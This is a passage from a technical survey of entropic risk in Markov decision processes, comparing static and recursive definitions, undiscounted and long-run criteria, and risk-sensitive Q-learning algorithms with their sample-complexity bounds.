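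The three-state example doesn't contradict this result, because its process never ends and K is infinite. The static parameter takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps to fade. A process that lasts 20 steps on average ends before the parameter has faded much, and the closer γ is to 1, the less it fades by then. In a process that never ends, the parameter fades completely for any γ below 1.

Changing the example slightly shows this. Suppose that, after the high or low state, the process ends with probability 0.1 instead of always returning to s. At γ = 0.99, the static value is 2.54 for always choosing b and 2.36 for always choosing a. Porteus's values are 2.50 and 2.31, respectively. So b is better under both definitions, and the two definitions give similar values.

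### The case for the static definition

The main argument for the static definition is that it is easy to interpret, as Delage pointed out. Rojas and Lee agree, as do Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz. A user can check the static value by simulating many runs, and two policies with the same return distribution always have the same static value.

The fixed-risk recursion can give such policies different values. Let β = −1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 0 or 10 at step 20. The agent cannot use the result before then. The table gives the value at the start, with the discount applied outside the entropic risk measure.

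| When she learns the result | Static value | Fixed-risk recursion |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 0.434 | 0.417 |
| step 20 | 0.434 | 0.084 |

If she learns early, the recursion evaluates a gamble that discounting has already shrunk to 0 or 1.35. If she learns late, it evaluates the full gamble between 0 and 10, then discounts the result. A risk-averse agent using this recursion would therefore give up some reward to learn the outcome early, and a risk-seeking agent would give up some to learn it late. Without discounting, the timing doesn't matter, by the tower property.

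Economists have defended this sensitivity as a preference in its own right. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for a person who distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) analyses finite-horizon decision problems with such preferences. *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) defines a "timing premium" for early resolution and derives the forms of utility implied by different attitudes to timing.

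The recursion imposes a preference for early information on everyone who uses it. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) ask whether you would pay to learn your lifetime consumption now if it were already fixed but unknown to you. In recursive utility models the answer can be yes even when the information is useless. Some people might pay to end the suspense, but it is hard to see why the designer of an inventory system would want the system to pay for useless information. A designer who chose the recursion for its stationary policy may not know that the system has this preference.

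### The case for the recursion

The recursion's main advantages are practical. It needs one value per state and one decision rule, and the rule stays optimal when the agent solves the problem again. An agent following an optimal static plan needs a clock that started at the right moment, which is awkward for a system that runs indefinitely, where step 0 may be an arbitrary date.

Control engineers face the same choice in problems where the state changes linearly, costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting* (Hopkins, 1994) solves the static version, and the optimal control varies over time even though the coefficients are constant and the horizon is infinite. *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014) formulates a different discounted version. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe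 this version as recursive entropic cost, which does not weaken the risk adjustment over time.

The adversary interpretation is a reason to keep the risk parameter fixed across steps. If a negative β expresses doubt about the transition probabilities, the static objective gives that doubt less and less weight at later steps, even though the model is no more reliable at step 50 than at step 0. An agent that follows the recursion guards against model error equally at every step.

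Mortensen and Talebi make the related argument that controlling the risk of the whole trajectory may still let the agent enter dangerous states, whereas the recursion discourages this at every step. In an example by Thoppe and colleagues, one state has a safe action, which gives reward 0 and leaves the state unchanged, and a risky action, which gives reward 1 but leads with probability 0.01 to a state where every later reward is −10. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risky action. The recursion with β = −0.1 values that action at −47.59, so the agent always takes the safe action.

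Under the static objective at the same β, the agent starts with the safe action, because taking the risky action once at the start is worth −43.07. From step 37 onwards it always takes the risky action, because a loss of 100 then counts as only about 2 when valued from step 0. It therefore eventually falls into the bad state with probability 1.

If γ describes real preferences, the discount factor is to blame for the fading caution, since someone who cares about a disaster at step 37 nearly as much as about one today should not set γ to 0.9. But designers often pick γ to make the computation converge, and then the fading caution is an accident that the recursion avoids. The recursion can also be too cautious, as Mortensen and Talebi acknowledge, and the three-state example shows the resulting loss when the total return is what matters.

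It seems unavoidable that each definition gives up a desirable property. Kubler, Selden and Wei, in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that standard models of dynamic preference cannot in general combine three properties: time consistency, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when uncertainty resolves. Both definitions here separate the attitudes to time and risk, since γ and β can be set independently. The static definition is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves but is not time-consistent if the agent reapplies the same β later, while the fixed-risk recursion is time-consistent but not indifferent to timing. Risk-neutral agents have both properties, but only because they have no separate attitude to risk.

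The conflict may be mild in particular problems. For a choice between consumption and investment, Kubler and colleagues find conditions under which all three properties hold, and show that realistic departures from those conditions can produce surprisingly small violations of time consistency. For the exponential criterion, the example with a 10% chance of ending also suggests that the conflict can be mild. When the process is likely to end well before the discount weight has fallen much, either definition works, and the recursion is easier to solve. When the process is likely to run longer, the designer has to decide whether β describes caution about the total return, as seen from the start, or caution at every step.

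## Do the definitions agree on an endless horizon without discounting?

Without a discount factor, the risk parameter can stay constant over time. The static and dynamic values of the first n rewards are then equal for every n by the tower property, so they have the same limit as n grows, though that limit can be infinite.

### When the total is finite

Suppose a leaking pipe costs 1 a day. At the end of each day the leak continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops for good. It lasts N days, where N equals n with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) and has a mean of 10. The return is −N, so for negative β the exponential average is

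E[exp(|β|N)] = Σ_n 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) exp(|β|n) = 0.1 exp(|β|) / (1 − 0.9 exp(|β|)).

Each extra day multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the exponential by exp(|β|). The sum converges only if the product of these factors is below 1, so |β| must be below log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. For more risk-averse agents the value is −∞, even though the leak is certain to stop eventually.

| β | Leak that stops at random | Sure cost of 1 a day, discounted at 0.9 |
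|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −∞ | −10 |
| −0.1 | −30.3 | −10 |
| −0.05 | −13.4 | −10 |
| −0.01 | −10.5 | −10 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −8.3 | −10 |

The dynamic definition gives the same middle column. Its multiplicative form is W = exp(|β|)(0.9 W + 0.1), which has the solution above when |β| is below 0.105. Solving this equation at β = −0.2 gives W = −1.23, which is impossible because an average of exponentials is positive. Working backwards from W = 1 avoids the mistake, because W then grows without limit.

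For the adversary who distorts the odds, making the leak continue for certain takes log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 units of relative entropy a day, which adds 0.105/|β| to the agent's value. The threshold is |β| = 0.105 because above it the addition is less than the daily cost of 1, so the adversary can lower the value without limit. At β = −0.05, the addition would be 2.1 a day, so the adversary raises the chance of continuing only to 0.946. The leak then lasts 18.6 days on average, the total addition is 5.2, and the value is −13.4.

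If each day brought a gain of 1 instead, a risk-averse agent's value would be finite at every β, and only a risk-seeking agent's could be infinite. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, show that with nonnegative rewards, the risk-averse value is infinite only if an infinite total is certain. In their example, an agent collects 2 and then chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of nothing or an endless stream of rewards. The gamble has an infinite mean, but at β = −0.693 the entropic value of the total is 3 with the gamble and 6 with the sure option. Entropic risk can therefore compare some policies that the mean cannot.

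### Discounting is not random termination

In risk-neutral problems, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance of ending after each step. A discounted problem can be converted into an undiscounted one by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining probability 1 − γ to a final state with no rewards. Every stationary policy's expected total reward in the new problem equals its expected discounted total in the original.

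The last column of the table shows that this equivalence fails once risk matters. A sure cost of 1 a day, discounted at 0.9, adds up to 10, and a sure amount has the same entropic risk at every β. The fixed-risk recursion also gives −10. The leak has the same mean cost but an uncertain duration, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* makes the same comparison with a cost of 0.2 per step and finds that β affects the value only in the version with random termination.

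The choice of model can change the best decision. Suppose a plumber can stop the leak immediately for 12. In the discounted model, waiting costs 10 whatever the agent's attitude to risk, so calling the plumber is never optimal. If the model instead treats the leak's duration as random, an agent with β = −0.05 values waiting at −13.4 and calls the plumber.

The right model therefore depends on what γ stands for. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* cite the statistician Peter Whittle's discussion of why discounting is hard to interpret in risk-sensitive problems. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) points out that interest and inflation justify discounting in finance, but many robotics tasks and games have final states and no such reason to discount. If γ represents a chance of ending, the ending belongs in the transition probabilities, where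 the risk measure can account for it.

### The total-reward criterion

The total-reward criterion applies entropic risk to the undiscounted sum of all rewards. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* studies it for risk-averse agents in problems with finitely many states and actions. The main condition is that the problem is transient, meaning that under every deterministic stationary policy, the expected number of visits to each state other than the final one is finite. Rewards may be positive or negative.

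For a fixed stationary policy, let M be the disutility matrix from the multiplicative form, restricted to the non-final states. Let b(s) be the probability of ending from s, multiplied by exp(β times the reward for that step). If W_n is the exponential average over n steps, then

W_n = M W_{n−1} + b, with W_0 = 1.

Repeated substitution gives M^n 1 + (I + M + … + M^(n−1)) b. This is the matrix version of the series for the leak, where M is the single number 0.9 exp(|β|). The series converges if the spectral radius of M, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is below 1. The limit is then

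W = (I − M)⁻¹ b.

This condition is also necessary because the process is transient. M has a nonnegative left eigenvector f for its spectral radius λ, and f · b is positive because the process can end from every state. Multiplying the series by f gives f · b times 1 + λ + λ² + …, which is finite only if λ is below 1.

A transient problem can still have λ ≥ 1, as in the leak example at β = −0.2. But at β = 0, M is the plain transition matrix, whose spectral radius is below 1 in any transient problem. Eigenvalues change continuously with β and there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so every such policy has a finite value when β is close enough to zero.

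### Why a stationary policy is optimal

Without discounting, an agent who returns to a state faces the same problem as before, because β has not changed and, by shift additivity, the rewards already collected do not affect which policy is best. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* proves that whenever the optimal value is finite, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, including randomized and history-dependent ones.

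The proof traps the optimal n-step values between two sequences. For a risk-averse agent, a smaller W is better, and the best update is

W_{k+1}(s) = min over a of { Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) exp(β r(s, a, s')) W_k(s') + b_a(s) }.

1. Start this update from W = 0, which treats an unfinished run as infinitely good. The results rise at every update but never exceed the true optimal values, so they converge if those values stay bounded.
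2. Take the actions that attain the minimum at the limit. They define a stationary policy with a finite W, so its matrix has a spectral radius below 1.
3. Follow this policy from the correct starting value, W = 1. The results cannot be better than the optimal n-step values. Since powers of the matrix shrink to zero, the starting value stops mattering, and the results converge to the limit found in step 1.

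The optimal values lie between the two sequences, so they have the same limit, and the stationary policy attains it. Computing the first sequence is an algorithm called exponential value iteration. For the leak at β = −0.05, each update multiplies the error in W by 0.946, so 84 updates bring it within 1%. At β = −0.1 the factor is 0.995, and it takes 860 updates. Planning therefore becomes slower as β approaches the threshold, whereas in the fixed-risk recursion the discount factor sets the speed.

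Policy iteration and linear programming also work. Policy iteration solves the linear equation for the current policy's W and then improves the policy, but it must start from a policy with a finite value, and the paper gives no practical way to find one. Linear programming doesn't need a starting policy. It maximises the sum of W(s) over all states, subject to the condition that W(s) is at most the bracket in the update for every action. For the leak at β = −0.05, the only condition is W ≤ 0.946 W + 0.105, so the maximum is W = 1.95. At β = −0.2, every positive W satisfies the condition, so the program has no maximum, which is consistent with the infinite cost.

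### How this compares with earlier conditions

*Optimal stopping, exponential utility, and linear programming* (Denardo and Rothblum, 1979) applied linear programming to stopping problems with exponential utility decades earlier. Most later work on total rewards required every reward to have the same sign. If all rewards are negative, ending is better than any other state, and if all are positive, it is worse. The gambler's problem below has both kinds of ending.

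Baier and colleagues use the fixed sign of the rewards to turn the problem into one of reaching a target. With nonnegative rewards and negative β, exp(βr) lies between 0 and 1, so we can treat it as the probability of surviving a step. W is then the probability of surviving until the process reaches a state with no further rewards, and the agent tries to make it as small as possible. In their example at β = −0.693, collecting 2 leaves a survival probability of 1/4. The sure 4 reduces this to 1/64, whereas the gamble reduces it only to 1/8. Memory and randomisation do not help in problems of reaching a target, so they do not help here either, even against an opponent who controls some of the states.

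That result does not require the process to end, so the equation for W may have many solutions. If all rewards are zero, every constant solves it. Baier and colleagues set W to 1 in states where no reward can follow and to 0 in states where the agent can guarantee an infinite total, and the optimal W is the smallest solution. In a transient problem with a finite value, the equation has only one solution.

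They also note that exact computation is difficult because exp(βr) is usually irrational, even when β and r are simple fractions. With the usual base e, their method for deciding exactly whether the optimal value exceeds a threshold depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory. Approximating the value is easier. In a decision process, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the model, the number of digits required and the magnitude of the rewards.

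Transience guarantees even less for other nested measures. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* corrects an earlier theorem by showing that nested CVaR can be infinite in a transient problem. For the leak, nested CVaR at any level up to 90% counts only the outcome in which the leak continues, so the value falls by 1 at every step without limit. The static measures are finite. Static CVaR is −31.8 at the 10% level, and static EVaR, which optimizes an entropic measure over β, is about −46.9, reached near β = −0.084. Su and colleagues note that EVaR is always finite in transient problems. One reason is that the optimization can always use a β close enough to zero.

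The best policy for EVaR is optimal for entropic risk at some β, so a stationary policy can come within any chosen error of it. With discounting, the best policy generally has to change over time. The paper tests this on a gambler with up to 7 units of capital who wins each bet with probability 0.68. She receives her final capital if she quits or reaches 7, and loses 1 if she goes broke. At an EVaR level of 20%, the best policy is to quit at once. At 40%, she bets one unit at a time and quits if she has one unit left, so in 7,000 simulated games she always ended with 1 or 7. At 90%, she makes larger bets and ends with 7 or goes broke.

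### The long-run average

Many processes never end, so their total reward is infinite under every policy. Howard and Matheson therefore compared policies by the certainty equivalent per step:

J = lim (1/n) ρ_β(r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{n−1}) as n → ∞.

The static and dynamic definitions agree here too, because they agree for every n. Now let M cover all the states. The exponential average over n steps is M^n applied to a column of ones. Howard and Matheson assumed that under every stationary policy the process can move from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, M then has a positive eigenvalue λ larger in absolute value than all the others, and the exponential average grows or shrinks like λ^n. It follows that

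J = (1/β) log λ.

For example, a shop earns 0 on a poor day and 2 on a good day, and each day is the same as the last with probability 0.9. Half the days are good in the long run, so the mean is 1 a day. At β = −1,

M = [ 0.9, 0.1 ; 0.0135, 0.1218 ],

and its largest eigenvalue is 0.9017, so J is 0.103. If good and poor days were independent, J would be 0.566. The shop's mean is the same in both cases, but long runs of poor days are much more likely when conditions persist. The adversary raises the chance that a poor day follows a poor day from 0.9 to 0.998, and lowers the chance that a good day follows a good day from 0.9 to 0.135.

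*On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration* (2023) describes the eigenvector as exp(βh), where h(s) is the relative value of starting in state s. The eigenvector is unique up to a multiplicative constant, so h is unique up to an added constant. For the shop, starting on a good day is worth 4.05 more than starting on a poor day. As β approaches zero, J approaches the ordinary average reward.

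Choosing the best action in each state gives the optimality equation

J + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) exp(β h(s')) }.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print a version of the equation for costs that lacks the logarithm. A process with one state and a cost of 1 at every step shows that this is a mistake. With risk parameter 1 and h = 0, the printed equation gives an average cost of 2, and adding a constant to h changes the answer. With the logarithm, the answer is 1 for every h. The left-hand side is then already the average cost, so they also don't need to divide by the risk parameter. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*, give the correct equation in exponential form.

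The long-run average is also the limit of the fixed-risk recursion as γ approaches 1, but not of the static discounted value. In the three-state process by Thoppe and colleagues, at β = −1, always choosing a has a long-run average of 0.337 and always choosing b has 0.391. Porteus's values, multiplied by 1 − γ, approach these averages as γ approaches 1. The static objective prefers a however close γ is to 1, and switches to b only when there is no discounting.

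### Why the starting state can matter

States that the process visits only for a while do not affect a risk-neutral long-run average. If every policy eventually leads to the same final state, this average is the same from every starting state. The risk-sensitive average can still depend on the starting state, because a small chance of staying in a bad state for a very long time can dominate the exponential average.

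Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández give an example that contains the leak. State 0 is absorbing and has zero cost. State 1 has a cost of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to state 0. State 2 has a cost of 2 per step, and the process stays there with probability 0.81. In state 1 the agent may also move to state 2, but this is never worthwhile.

Every policy reaches state 0, so the risk-neutral average is 0 from every starting state. Without the useless action, M is triangular, and its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 1, 0.9 exp(|β|) and 0.81 exp(2|β|). The growth rate from a state is the largest diagonal entry among the states reachable from it.

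| Start | Growth factor at β = −0.05 | Average reward at β = −0.05 | Growth factor at β = −0.2 | Average reward at β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | −0.473 |
| state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.208 | −0.946 |

The threshold is again |β| = 0.105. Below it, the optimality equation holds with J = 0. Above it, the average depends on the starting state, so no single J can solve the equation. At exactly 0.105, the average is 0 from every starting state, but the equation still has no solution, because in state 1 it would require exp(βh(1)) to equal itself plus a positive term for the chance of moving to state 0.

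Howard and Matheson's condition rules out such cases because it does not allow temporary states. For weaker conditions, most earlier results require |β| to be small. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández allow any risk-averse β, provided there is some state that every stationary policy reaches within a bounded expected time. They prove that

J⋆(s) = max over a of min { J⋆(s') : P(s' | s, a) > 0 },

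here translated from costs to rewards. A state is worth as much as the worst state that its best action might lead to, however small the probability. In the example at β = −0.2, staying in state 1 can lead to states with averages of −0.473 and 0, and moving to state 2 leads to −0.946, so the best choice gives −0.473. This equation alone does not determine J⋆, because any constant satisfies it. They therefore add a second condition, similar to the optimality equation but with an inequality, and show that J⋆ is the highest reward average that the two conditions allow.

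## How does the choice of definition change learning from samples?

The recursions in the previous sections require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Instead, it has to learn from many samples, in each of which it takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r, and moves to a state s'. Samples are good for estimating ordinary averages, but entropic risk takes the logarithm of an average. The definition of value determines how the agent can handle this logarithm and how much data it needs.

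### Why one sample misleads

Q-learning, the standard way to learn without a model, keeps a table of Q-values. After each step it moves one entry a little way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ],

where η is the step size. A single target is noisy, but the average target over next states is exactly the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The target is therefore unbiased, and the noise cancels out over many updates.

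The fixed-risk recursion has a different right-hand side:

r + (γ/β) log E[exp(β max_{a'} Q(s', a'))].

If the agent replaces the expectation with a single sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving the ordinary Q-learning target r + γ max Q(s', a'). This target doesn't depend on β, so the agent learns risk-neutral values however long it trains.

Averaging several samples before taking the logarithm reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Take the earlier fair coin that makes the next state worth 0 or 2, which has an entropic value of 0.566 at β = −1 and a mean of 1. The average estimate is 1 with one sample, 0.783 with two and 0.598 with ten. By Jensen's inequality, the average estimate always lies between the entropic value and the mean, for either sign of β. With n samples, the error is about D/(2|β|n), where

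D = Var(exp(βX)) / E[exp(βX)]²

is the relative variance of the exponential. For this coin D is only 0.58.

### Averaging exponentials instead

The logarithm disappears if the agent learns the multiplicative form W = exp(βQ). Without discounting, and for negative β,

W(s, a) = exp(βr) E[min_{a'} W(s', a')].

The expectation is now outermost, so one sample gives an unbiased target. But a few rare samples may account for most of the average. Suppose an action gives reward 0 with probability 0.001 and 10 otherwise. At β = −1 its entropic value is 6.86. An agent that tries it 100 times has a 0.90 probability of never seeing the 0 reward, in which case it estimates the value at exactly 10. If it sees the 0 reward once, it estimates 4.60. The average of exponentials is correct over many batches of 100, but no single batch gives a good estimate of the value. Here D is about 914, so the agent needs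 about 91,000 samples to bring the typical error in the value down to 0.1.

The recursion also helps when only the static value matters. The obvious way to estimate that value is to simulate many complete runs and average exp(βR). For the leak that costs 1 a day and continues with probability 0.9, the static value is finite when |β| is below 0.105, but the variance of exp(βR) is finite only when |β| is below half of that. At β = −0.1, the value is −30.3 and the average has infinite variance. Learning one day at a time avoids the infinite variance because each day has only two outcomes.

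However, a small error in the estimated probabilities can have a large effect. At β = −0.1, the value is −∞ if the chance of continuing exceeds 0.9048. An agent that observes 1,000 days estimates this chance with a standard error of about 0.0095, so it wrongly concludes that the value is −∞ about 30% of the time.

### The exponential Bellman equation

Early learning algorithms with performance guarantees didn't make full use of the multiplicative form, because they converted their estimates back to ordinary values at every step by taking a logarithm. When W is small, the slope of the logarithm can be as large as exp(|β|H), where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Each conversion can therefore magnify the error by that factor, and H conversions can magnify it by exp(|β|H²).

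Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, kept the recursion in exponential form and took the logarithm only at the end. Errors then add up over the steps instead of multiplying. They also changed the exploration bonus, an amount the algorithm adds to its estimates for rarely tried actions so that it will try them. Their bonus shrinks as the number of visits grows. It also shrinks as fewer steps remain, because less remaining reward means a narrower range of exponentials.

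### Two estimates at different speeds

The algorithms of Fei and colleagues are for problems with a fixed number of steps. For the discounted fixed-risk recursion, Thoppe and colleagues propose two versions of Q-learning for risk-averse agents. One of them keeps a second table g(s, a) that estimates the average inside the logarithm:

g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + b_n [ exp(βr/γ + β max_{a'} Q(s', a')) − g(s, a) ],

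Q ← Q + a_n [ (γ/β) log g − Q ].

The ratio a_n/b_n of the two step sizes goes to zero. Q therefore changes so slowly that g averages over many next states before its target moves, and the algorithm takes the logarithm of an average rather than of one sample. Thoppe and colleagues prove that Q converges to the optimal values with probability 1, even if the data come from one continuing run, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and action.

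They also bound the speed of convergence for independently drawn samples. If a_n = (n+1)^(−0.9) and b_n = (n+1)^(−0.8), the long-run error shrinks like n^(−0.4), so reducing it tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates. Exponents closer to 1 bring the rate close to the best possible n^(−0.5), at which the same reduction takes 100 times as many. However, the bound also contains a term for the error in the starting values, which is proportional to exp(−n^0.1) when the exponents are 0.9 and 0.8 and γ = 0.9. This exponential factor is still about 0.019 after a million updates, and it shrinks even more slowly when the exponent of a_n is closer to 1.

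### One table in exponential form

The other algorithm needs only one table, x(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)/γ), and one step size:

x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + a_n [ exp(βr/γ) (min_{a'} x(s', a'))^γ − x(s, a) ].

Learning exp(βQ/γ) instead of exp(βQ) makes an estimate from a single sample unbiased, because the power γ that comes from discounting then applies to each next state's value before averaging. With exp(βQ), discounting raises the whole average to the power γ, so a single-sample estimate is biased. Borkar used similar exponential updates for the long-run average objective in 2002.

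An alternative is to update x by multiplication, replacing it with x^(1−a_n) times the target to the power a_n. Thoppe and colleagues reject this update because it averages the logarithm of the target. Written in terms of Q, it is exactly risk-neutral Q-learning.

The convergence proof for the one-table algorithm starts with bounds m and M such that every entry of x lies between m and M times its correct value. Applying the recursion changes these bounds to m^γ and M^γ. Since γ is below 1, both new bounds are closer to 1 than the old ones, so repeating the recursion makes x converge to the solution. Thoppe and colleagues prove a convergence rate only for a version that learns a single number. The rate is n^(−0.5) up to logarithmic factors, and the step size that achieves it depends on the unknown solution.

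The one-table algorithm changes one entry per update, whereas the two-table algorithm updates all of Q at every step unless the designer limits it to one entry. Thoppe and colleagues therefore prefer the one-table algorithm for computation, but they expect the two-table algorithm to be easier to extend to neural networks and other approximations.

Neither algorithm removes the difficulty with rare samples. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, β is −0.1, γ is 0.9, and the risky action leads with probability 0.01 to a state worth −100. Once the agent has learned the values of the other states, the target for the risky action is 0.895 in 99 samples out of 100 and about 19,700 in the other. The average is 198, which corresponds to the correct value of −47.59. Until the first bad sample arrives, the agent values the risky action at 1 and prefers it to the safe one. With a step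 size of 0.1, the first bad sample lowers this value to −68. Each good sample then raises it by about 0.95, so after about 70 good samples the effect of the bad one has mostly disappeared. The step size has to shrink over time to prevent these swings.

### Elicitability and the total reward

Su and colleagues avoid the logarithm in a different way, for the undiscounted total reward. They use the fact that entropic risk is elicitable. A statistic is elicitable if it is the number y that minimises the average of some loss function. The mean, for example, minimises the average squared error. For negative β, entropic risk minimises the average of

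ℓ(X − y), where ℓ(z) = z − (exp(βz) − 1)/β.

Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives E[exp(β(X − y))] = 1, so exp(βy) = E[exp(βX)] and y = ρ_β(X). The agent can therefore take small steps down the slope of the loss, one sample at a time, without ever computing a logarithm:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) − η [ exp(βz) − 1 ], where z = r + max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

Here z is how much better the outcome was than the agent expected. At β = −1, an outcome that is 2 better than expected raises Q by 0.86η, and one that is 2 worse lowers it by 6.39η. For the coin worth 0 or 2, the upward and downward updates balance at Q = 0.566. For small z, the update is approximately ordinary Q-learning with step size η|β|.

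The exponent contains only the surprise z, not the whole return, which keeps the numbers smaller in most updates. The same loss also works for the discounted fixed-risk recursion, with β/γ in the exponent and a discounted next value in z. In the risky-action example, however, the bad outcome would still give exp(βz/γ) ≈ 22,000.

Su and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and z stays within fixed bounds, but they give no convergence rate. The bounds are necessary because the total reward can be −∞ when β is too negative. If z leaves the bounds, the algorithm reports −∞. Su and colleagues acknowledge that tight bounds can make the algorithm fail on a solvable problem, while loose ones make it slow to detect a total reward of −∞.

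The agent can learn values for many β from the same samples, which gives a method for EVaR. Su and colleagues space the β so that the penalty log(1/α)/|β| falls by a chosen tolerance from one β to the next. They then choose the policy with the highest score, as in the method for known probabilities.

They tested this on a grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.91. At the 20% level, the learned EVaR came close to the exact value from linear programming after about 20,000 samples, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across six random seeds. The gambler's problem took about as many samples.

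Another of their results looks wrong. In 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for the 20% level had returns between 0 and 2 with a mean of 1.92, and the policy for the 60% level had returns between −1 and 2 with a mean of −0.074. EVaR always lies between the worst outcome and the mean. At the 60% level, the first policy's EVaR is therefore at least 0 and the second's is at most −0.074, so the second can't be optimal. Either the learning failed at that level or the reported figures contain an error.

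### Where the exponential cost comes from

How much data an agent needs depends mainly on D, the relative variance of the exponential. Suppose X can lie anywhere in a range of width G. The largest possible D is then

Φ(|β|G) / 4, where Φ(x) = exp(x) + exp(−x) − 2.

Φ(x) is about x² for small x and about exp(x) for large x. The strongest bounds below all contain Φ. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, show that D also measures the distance between the true law of the return and the tilted law that the adversary from the introduction would choose. An agent that learns from ordinary samples draws from the true law but is trying to estimate an average under the tilted one.

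The distribution with the largest D has two outcomes. For a risk-averse agent, the worst outcome in the range has probability 1/(1 + exp(|β|G)), and the best outcome has the remaining probability. At β = −1 and G = 10, the worst outcome happens about once in 22,000 tries, but it contributes half of E[exp(βX)] and lowers the value from 10 to 9.31. An agent can't learn about this reduction from samples that don't include the worst outcome. For a risk-seeking agent, the hard case is an equally rare best outcome.

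### Data needed with a fixed number of steps

Without discounting, the static and dynamic definitions give deterministic policies the same value, so the same bounds apply to both. Two common measures of learning are regret and sample complexity. Regret is the total value the agent loses over K episodes, compared with following the best policy from the start. Sample complexity is the number of episodes after which the agent can output a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

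Essakine and Vernade give the history of the regret bounds. All of them have the form (F/|β|) × √(…K), up to logarithmic factors, with rewards between 0 and 1. The last column shows F for |β| = 0.5 and H = 10.

| Bound | Exponential factor F | Under the square root | F in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues (2020) | exp(3\|β\|H²) − 1 | S²AK | about 10⁶⁵ |
| Fei and colleagues (2021) | exp(\|β\|H) − 1 | H²S²AK | 147 |
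| Hu and Leung (2023) | exp(\|β\|H) − 1 | H²SAK | 147 |
| Essakine and Vernade, upper | √Φ(\|β\|G) | HSAK | 12.1 |
| Essakine and Vernade, lower | √Φ(\|β\|G) | HSAK | 12.1 |

G is the largest total reward possible in one episode, and the example sets it to H. Since √Φ(x) is about exp(x/2), the 2026 result halves the exponent and matches its lower bound. Its upper bound has a second term, of order exp(|β|H)S²AH/|β|, which grows only logarithmically with K. In the example, with 20 states and 4 actions, this term is the larger of the two for roughly the first 47 million episodes, ignoring logarithms, so the halved exponent determines the size of the bound only in very long training.

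For naming a good policy, the number of episodes needed is, for small ε and up to logarithms,

SAH Φ(|β|G) / (β²ε²).

Essakine and Vernade prove an upper and a lower bound of this order. A simple conversion of the earlier regret bounds would give exp(2|β|H) instead of exp(|β|G). Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each exponential value, follows the optimistic one, and stops when the possible gap to the best policy is small relative to the current estimate. The stopping rule uses a ratio because a difference between two values corresponds to a ratio of their exponentials.

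The lower bound comes from a problem in which the agent must find the one combination of time, state and action that slightly improves its odds of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the risk-averse case, the chance of missing that state is close to exp(−|β|H), as in the two-outcome distribution above. Finding the right combination requires comparing the frequencies of very rare failures, so no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on |β|H in such a problem.

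Other problems can be much easier. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the only reward is 1, given at the goal. Then G is 1, and at |β| = 0.2 the factor exp(|β|G) is 1.2, while exp(|β|H) is 485 million. Essakine and Vernade's algorithm doesn't need G in advance. The constants in their proof include exp(13), about 442,000, so the bounds are useful for comparing problems but not for choosing the length of a training run. On a problem with eight states, their method had lower regret than the earlier algorithms, and the advantage grew with |β|.

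### Data needed for the fixed-risk recursion

Mortensen and Talebi study the discounted recursion when the agent has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so the agent does not need to explore. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and repeats the fixed-risk update with these estimates until it converges.

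With rewards between 0 and 1, the value can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the exponent is x = |β|/(1 − γ). Mortensen and Talebi's 2025 bound on the samples that suffice to learn Q within ε is

2SAγ² (exp(x) − 1)² log(2SA/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²).

In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully. For small ε they obtain

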